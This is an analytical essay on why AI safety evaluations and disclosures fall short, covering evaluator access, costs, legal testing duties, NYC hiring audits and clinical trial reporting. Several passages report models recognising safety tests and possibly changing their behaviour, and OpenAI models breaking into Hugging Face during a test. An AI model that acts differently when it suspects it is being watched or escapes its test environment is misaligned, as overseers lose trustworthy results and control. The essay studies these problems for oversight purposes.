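Outside evaluators have less control over the schedule than the company's own staff. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. The article, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, also describes researchers who share one connection to the model with other testers. The company caps their use, so they reach the limit before finishing a large evaluation.

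METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days and ran a small number of its own tests, including one of open-ended research. It based its assessment primarily on what it knew about earlier models and on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. An evaluator with so little time can check whether the company's account is plausible, but it can't repeat most of the company's tests.

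Early access relieves the time pressure on evaluators, but the version they test may differ from the one released. METR (2026) dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 September 23, nearly seven weeks before the launch, and had tested a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". As with o1, it is unclear how far the results apply to the released version. A company could reduce this problem by letting evaluators repeat a few important tests on the final model, though that would put them back under time pressure.

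Some tests also need people with rare skills. For the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic had teams of experts use the model on two difficult scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. There were 16 participants in each, and nearly all said they couldn't have done the task within 16 hours without the model. If every participant worked for 16 hours, the exercise took

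32 × 16 = 512 hours

of expert time, before grading. At an assumed $200 an hour, that comes to about $102,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Finding enough suitable experts and getting them to work in the same few weeks is probably harder. The teams also had technical trouble with the software around the model, so some of their time may have gone on problems unrelated to its abilities.

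Cybersecurity tests can cost far more. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that the company would have to buy information about these flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A set of 20 would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million and would lose much of its value once the flaws became public. Evaluators want harder tests because many models now score highly on routine ones.

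Testing can itself be dangerous. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own during a safety test. Preventing this requires secure test environments and close monitoring, which make testing slower and more expensive. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests, so outsiders should begin testing well before a public launch. By that argument, even a complete system card is late if it is published on launch day.

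Companies create some of these burdens. A developer can raise an evaluator's usage limit or give access two weeks earlier, but it may have an incentive not to, because computing power is scarce and a longer test may delay a launch. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short windows, limited access and expensive tests are all "downstream" of companies granting access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side".

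### Models that recognise tests

More staff time can't fully solve the problem of models recognising safety tests. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2 looked for internal signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and that this was affecting a substantive choice. The signs were strong enough to count in 43% of the audit's conversations, compared with 32% for Opus 5. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

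cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, credits the company with measuring the problem and acknowledging that it lowers confidence in the results. But the post points out that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior. The 43% could include conversations in which the model behaved better because it suspected a test, and others in which it behaved worse or merely differently. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount a good score.

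Estimating the effect would require experiments, such as comparing the same situation with and without clues that it is a test. Friction and missing methods could both explain why the estimate is absent. They are weaker explanations for cheema's other complaint, that confusing wording and incomplete results make it hard to tell how common the awareness is. Anthropic already had those data, and a clearer explanation would have taken perhaps an hour to write. The lack of clarity may have been an oversight in a very long document, since a company trying to hide the problem would probably not have published the 43% figure.

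### Competition and weakened promises

Competition affects when companies launch models and therefore how long staff have to test them. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be faster, first and dominant had grown, and that safety standards were falling across the industry. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology concluded from the late reports that companies were releasing models too quickly. Neither had direct evidence of how Google or OpenAI chose a particular launch date, but the pattern fits their explanation.

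Companies have also loosened their own rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause is good evidence that competition matters, because it makes one company's precautions depend on another's. An outside review in July 2026 found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

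A company might drop a rule because experience has shown that it wastes time, which would be friction or justified doubt about the test's value. But it could then explain which test it had dropped and what it had learned, much as OpenAI did when it described one of its standard tests as saturated. Dropping a rule without explanation is easier to explain by a wish to avoid criticism.

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it slows down when needed.

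Both statements can be true, since a company can delay one launch and rush another. Robinson had seen 12 launches from the inside and would have known if the main problem was clumsy software or too few writers. Still, this is a single account from someone who was leaving the company. OpenAI could support its reply by publishing how often, and for how long, it has postponed launches to finish safety tests.

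### Conclusions the results don't support

Many reports contain plenty of results but no explanation of why those results make the model safe enough to release. In its 2025 system card for o3, OpenAI said its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have crossed its "High" threshold. The company published four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI considered it nearly saturated, and o3 matched or substantially beat experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why it still concluded that o3 was below the threshold, or what result would have changed that conclusion.

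Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar gap. Google concluded that the model lacked dangerous abilities with biological and other weapons because it did not "consistently or completely" help with the hardest steps. The published evidence was six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons and mentioned cut-offs for many tests, but mostly didn't explain what the cut-offs meant or which tests its judgment was based on.

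The problem persisted in November 2026. Independent graders estimated that reproducing the experts' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but they rated no plan above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was probably below the next biological threshold, but wanted to know how high the number would have to be to cross it. The post says the decisions rest on "vibes", but adds that they are good most of the time.

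A company that has spent hundreds of expert hours on a test could easily add a paragraph on how it interpreted the results, so the absence of these explanations is important evidence. Stating beforehand which score would stop a launch is more awkward, because if a model reached that score, the company would have to delay a product or publicly break its own rule. That favors the incentive explanation. But experts may also be unable to agree on the right score, since nobody has much experience estimating real-world harm from test results. Even then, a company could write that it had no firm threshold and had relied on judgment.

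Other weaknesses take a lot of work to fix. A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance, for example by giving it suitable tools and several attempts. When outsiders repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. Anthropic got 0.24 from Sonnet 3.7 on another set of research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from an older model.

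Good elicitation takes skill, computing power and repeated trials, so friction and missing skills could explain much of this. But incentives could also contribute, because a low score on a dangerous ability lets the launch go ahead, which gives testers little reason to spend another week trying to raise it. The same company would have a strong reason to keep trying if the score were for a benchmark it used in advertising.

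### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give some outsiders much deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

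These arrangements reduce several of the burdens that outside testers described. Evaluators who are already inside the company don't have to wait for a connection shortly before each launch, and they can ask staff what a puzzling result means. They can also examine models during training and internal use, as Hobbhahn recommends. Access doesn't have to be set up from scratch for each model. Embedded evaluators may still have to compete with the company's own researchers for computing power, and they will have just as much trouble with models that recognise tests.

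METR's assessments of Anthropic suggest how much evaluators can learn from better access. For the Mythos 5.2 card, METR had ordinary access to the model and some information from the company. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. In a separate assessment, METR used much more internal information and estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. METR could hardly have made that estimate by testing the model from outside, because it concerns how the company works.

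Mowshowitz used the estimate to challenge Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI autonomy. Publication was useful here because it let critics compare the company's judgment with independent evidence, though the decision remained Anthropic's.

Publication rights matter as much as access. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary in the Mythos 5.2 card before METR signed off on it. The embedded staff are in a stronger position because the company can't veto what they write. Narrow redactions are reasonable where a report might reveal how to build a weapon or break into a system, but readers can't check whether a redaction was narrow unless the evaluator is at least allowed to say that something important is missing. OpenAI's right to ask for delays could also matter a great deal, because a critical report published a month after launch can't inform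 decisions about using the model in that first month.

The companies also choose the evaluators and agree on the scope with them. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes that questions remain about the field's independence and the state of its science. METR worked on the Mythos cards under an unpaid agreement, which removes one source of pressure, but the problem Chan described remains because a company that grants access voluntarily can decline to renew it. METR also has no legal powers, unlike the regulators that bank examiners normally work for.

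Giving evaluators better access doesn't oblige a company to act on their findings, either. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and specialist organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers classified 179 of the findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a model change, new safeguard or access restriction, that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

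Companies may have fixed some of the problems without announcing it, or had good reasons to think the risk was small. The count includes only public responses, so it doesn't measure how many dangers remained. But a company that has made a repair can link it to the finding in a sentence or two, so friction is a poor reason not to. Repairing a model can be difficult and expensive. An embedded evaluator can help by explaining the fault to the engineers, but only the company can decide to postpone a launch while they fix it.

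## Legal duties to test and disclose

A company that breaks a voluntary promise to test its models pays little for doing so. A legal duty adds a penalty. If a regulator fines a share q of those who skip the work, and each fine costs them F, the decision rule becomes

pL + r + qF > c

Legislators set the fine, F, but even a large fine adds nothing if q is zero. The value of q depends on whether anyone can tell which companies the law covers and which have failed to comply, and on whether the regulator is willing to act.

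### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. The department began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

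Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. The main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing the figure.

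The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. A tool meets the city's definition if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each chooses to give the score.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on early compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 students posing as job seekers searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found, wrote to the employers, and counted 18 with a published audit (5%) and 13 with a notice (3%). Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

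The researchers could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might still be looking for an auditor. They call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, so it complied without testing anything.

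The effort of hiring an outside auditor and collecting data explains some of the missing audits, but not all of them. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. Posting a finished audit takes minutes, but a low impact ratio can help somebody sue the employer for discrimination, which could cost far more than the city's fine.

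The published results fit this account. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 2023 sample were below 0.8, although auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups and did not reply to the researchers. It may have stopped using the tool. The auditors' statements come from interviews and include no count of clients that held back results, but they are unusually direct evidence that firms run a test and then keep the result private.

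The fine was too unlikely to outweigh that fear. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for a single violation at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. An employer that saw a 1% chance of paying the maximum for a year would have an expected fine of $5,475, which is small compared with the possible cost of a discrimination case.

The real chance was probably lower. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review in which the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has since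 agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so q may rise.

New York's officials had no list of the employers required to have an audit, whereas GitHub could automatically check every account when it required two-factor login.

### Results of clinical trials

The US duty to report clinical trial results avoids much of this uncertainty. Under a 2007 law, the sponsors of certain trials must submit their results to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. A rule that took effect in 2017 tied the definition of a covered trial to information in the registry, so outsiders can work out which results are overdue and who must submit them.

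*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, covers 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of them, and for 63.8% when late reports are included. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of on-time reporting were 11.84 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest, after adjusting for the type of sponsor, the treatment and other factors. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the sponsors with the fewest trials had reported 10% of them on time, for example, odds 11.84 times as high would correspond to a rate of about 57%.

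Routine and support staff could explain this difference. An organisation with hundreds of trials has filled in the form many times and can pay someone to track the deadlines. A researcher with one trial has to learn the rules and the software, and may have no colleague who has seen the form before. DeVito and colleagues also interpret the difference as a sign that experience and internal procedures help.

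Universities have since added such support. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier survey of American academic organisations. Between 2016–17 and 2023, the share with a policy on reporting results rose from 35% to 68%, and the median staff time for registration and reporting rose from 0.08 to 0.5 of a full-time job. Only 162 of the 249 organisations from the first survey answered the second, and they may be the more diligent ones.

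*Improving ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (Patton, Basaca and Brown, 2018) describes a new central office at Stanford with two full-time employees who trained and supported researchers. Stanford's compliance rate improved by 62% in about a year and a half. The office also sent every department chair a monthly list of late trials, and senior leaders set targets. Patton and colleagues believe the initiative would have failed without the leaders' involvement. Stanford reduced the effort of complying and increased the pressure to comply at the same time, so its results can't separate the two effects.

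Other explanations for the gap between large and small sponsors are plausible. A large drug company will need the regulator's approval again and has a reputation to protect. A small company may run out of money when its only drug fails, and a university researcher may move to another job before the results are due. In the 2023 survey, only 34% of the organisations had a policy covering investigators who leave.

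Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time reporting rate of any sponsor type, at 31.4%, so resources alone clearly don't ensure on-time reporting. Companies reported on time more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported. This may be because companies have a good routine for most trials and a motive to hide a few. The data can't confirm this because they don't include the unreported results.

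### A large fine that nobody has paid

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors for every day that a trial's results are late. Keyes and colleagues put the maximum at $14,724 a day for each trial, or about $5.4 million a year. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fine.

The FDA has mostly sent letters. By April 2026, it had issued 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. As of July 2026, the list of formal notices in FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* pages showed no penalty against any of the eight recipients. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that two more companies received letters in October. When a campaign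 group petitioned for fines, the agency refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish the preliminary notices (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

On March 30, 2026, the FDA also sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It had found no submitted results for 29.6% of the trials it analysed. That share is lower than the 36.2% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, but the two figures may cover very different sets of trials. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the agency did not disclose which period it had examined.

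The duty seems to have had some effect even without fines. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 46% of 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017 had results in the registry. It cites a rate of 77% for trials under the federal mandates. The groups differ in other ways, so the law probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Letters about particular trials also worked well. By August 2021, more than 90% of the 57 recipients of a preliminary notice had submitted the missing information, typically within about three weeks of receiving it. The notice didn't shorten the form, so most of these sponsors could have completed it earlier. Some may have forgotten, and others may have responded to the threat of a fine. In either case, the regulator got the information by identifying the trial and contacting the person responsible for it. New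 York could not do this with employers it didn't know about.

### The new duties in California and Europe

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and outsiders' role in them. Publishing that report weeks after launch, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would break the law if the model was large enough to be covered.

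The European Union's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document the models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also run safety evaluations, including red teaming, and reduce the risks they find.

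| | California's SB 53 | EU: general-purpose models | EU: models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties need annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the EU designates |
| Safety testing | As the company's own framework describes | None required | Required |
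| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
| Dates | In force since January 1, 2026 | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 | The same |

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the EU's enforcement powers. A 3% fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million. California's maximum fine for each violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue, so it will matter mainly if a company breaks the law repeatedly or fears the publicity.

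The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form to make the paperwork easier. It has fields for the model's design, size, licence, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use, and it indicates which answers are for regulators and which are for companies building on the model. Training software could fill in much of this information. Providers don't have to publish the completed form, which reduces their fear of disclosure but prevents the public from checking it. Safety evaluation results go into separate reports for the regulator, which only providers of systemic-risk models have to write.

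California's approach leaves even more to the developer. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The reasoning is that legislators don't yet know enough to prescribe good tests, and disclosure will help them learn. According to the report, California still has to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation and settle questions such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

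These choices will determine whether SB 53 has the same weakness as Local Law 144. SB 53's threshold, a number of computing operations, is much clearer than Local Law 144's, which depends on how much weight a manager gives a score. But outsiders often don't know how much computing power a company used, so they may not be able to tell whether a missing report means that the model is below the threshold or that the company broke the law.

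### Early evidence from Hugging Face

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face for references to the AI Act a month after fines became possible. Of more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and demonstration apps, 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned it. Among model cards alone, about one in 2,000 did.

Most of these mentions were brief. The researchers classified 1,129 of the 1,394 as statements about compliance or responsibility, often a sentence or two saying that the developer complied or that users had to. Developers focused on who was responsible and rarely explained how they had met the requirements. Nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One relied on a computing threshold that comes from non-binding guidelines, not from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model.

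This is weak evidence that developers are breaking the law. Most models on the site are probably too narrow to count as general-purpose, and a developer can document a model properly without mentioning the law. Providers of free open-source models without systemic risk are also exempt from the technical documentation requirement, so many of these developers do not have to write the documentation that their model cards lack. But the exemption requires an open licence and public information about the model, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some developers wrongly assume they qualify.

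The share of models with any card was 66.4%, almost the same as the 67.0% Laufer and colleagues found in 2025. A law that exempts or doesn't reach most uploaders could hardly have raised that share much.

The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, told users that they had retired the models partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements. This resembles the case of the employer who stopped using hiring tools in New York. Withdrawing a nearly obsolete model can be easier than documenting it. Whether the withdrawal is a loss depends on how many people still needed the model and whether it was safe.

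### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates for the AI Act cover what it calls high-risk systems, such as hiring software, not general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. The total is between 5% and 9% of the system's value. A few months later, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, calculated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that a small company could face costs of up to €400,000.

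The estimates differ mainly because the Commission's figure is the extra cost of one more system, while the think tank's includes setting up a quality management system (company-wide procedures and records) from scratch. A study for the Commission had estimated the setup cost at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. A medical device maker that already has such a system would pay much less, while a start-up launching its first product might pay close to the higher figure. Both organisations also had a position to defend and were forecasting the effects of a draft that later changed.

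In the survey by Keyes and colleagues, organisations with 100 to 500 registered studies had an average of 0.61 full-time staff for trial reporting, and those with 501 to 1,000 had 0.80. At the midpoint of each range, this is about 0.20 staff per 100 studies in the smaller organisations and 0.11 in the larger ones. Much of the work, such as learning the rules and setting up a tracking system, therefore seems to be the same however many studies an organisation has, although the larger organisations may also be understaffed.

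Fixed costs are the best argument for exempting small developers. A company with one model has to learn the same rules as a company with 50 models, but on a much smaller budget. California's revenue threshold and Europe's open-source exemption both limit this burden. But they also excuse the developers whose documentation is thinnest, and a small developer's product can still harm people.

Supporters of a common form reply that a clear rule also saves work. Without one, each developer has to decide what to test, what to write and how much detail is enough. Of the three kinds of compliance burden, a form mainly reduces the learning burden. An engineer can also point to the form when a manager asks why the documentation is taking so long.

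The history of trial reporting gives this argument some support. DeVito and colleagues cite a 2015 study which found that sponsors had reported 13.4% of trials within a year. After the 2017 rule clarified who had to report, the figure was 40.9%. The true improvement was smaller, because the earlier study included trials that the law didn't cover. Still, if the law was unclear enough to mislead those researchers, it must also have been harder for sponsors to know their duties.

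A template helps less when the law's scope is unclear, because a small company may still spend a week with lawyers deciding whether its chatbot counts as a general-purpose model. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues propose that Hugging Face automatically check whether a model needs AI Act documentation, then prompt the developer and supply a template. This would remove much of the remaining effort for honest developers, but it would also make it very easy to fill the template with sentences like those already on the site.

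### Filing a report and running a good test

New York's bias audits show how little a filed document can reveal. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to November 2024, published in 44 reports. In 16% of the reports, the auditor used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. Some of these audits used a computer program to assign applicants random scores, so they did not measure how the hiring tool treats anyone.

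Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and the law allows auditors to leave those people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has A known applicants, of whom the tool selected S, and x further applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between

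S / (A + x) and (S + x) / (A + x)

In the earlier example, the tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, for an impact ratio of 0.8. Suppose 20 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 40/120, or 33%, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. If all 20 were women the tool selected, the rate would be 60/120, or 50%, and the ratio would be 1.

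This method showed that 70% of the impact ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, the share would fall to 28%. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where data were missing for the vast majority of applicants.

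The law allowed most of these weaknesses. Employers had to publish particular statistics, and auditors produced them whether or not they were informative. The law also requires a new audit every year for a tool that remains in use, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

Trial results are a more encouraging case. DeVito and colleagues cite research finding that entries on ClinicalTrials.gov are generally high quality and in many respects more complete than the journal articles about the same trials. Researchers choose a trial's main outcomes before it starts, the registry has a field for each result, and its staff check entries before publishing them. A good form leads to good entries here because the sponsor has already run a carefully designed experiment.

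Safety evaluations have no such common design. A developer can follow its own framework and file a complete report even if its testers made little effort to bring out the model's dangerous abilities. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, researchers object that the AI Act largely leaves providers to evaluate their own risks, and that companies tend to fit new duties into their existing routines. They add that even a well-run test can miss harms that depend on how people use the model, such as when very long conversations wear down its safeguards.

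Regulators can find some of these problems by repeating part of the work, as the Comptroller did with New York's 32 audits. An official who only checked that each company had posted an audit would have found nothing wrong. The European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models itself, so it could rerun a few of a provider's tests and compare the scores. It would need skilled staff and enough computing power and, like other evaluators, would have a problem when a model recognises that it is being tested.
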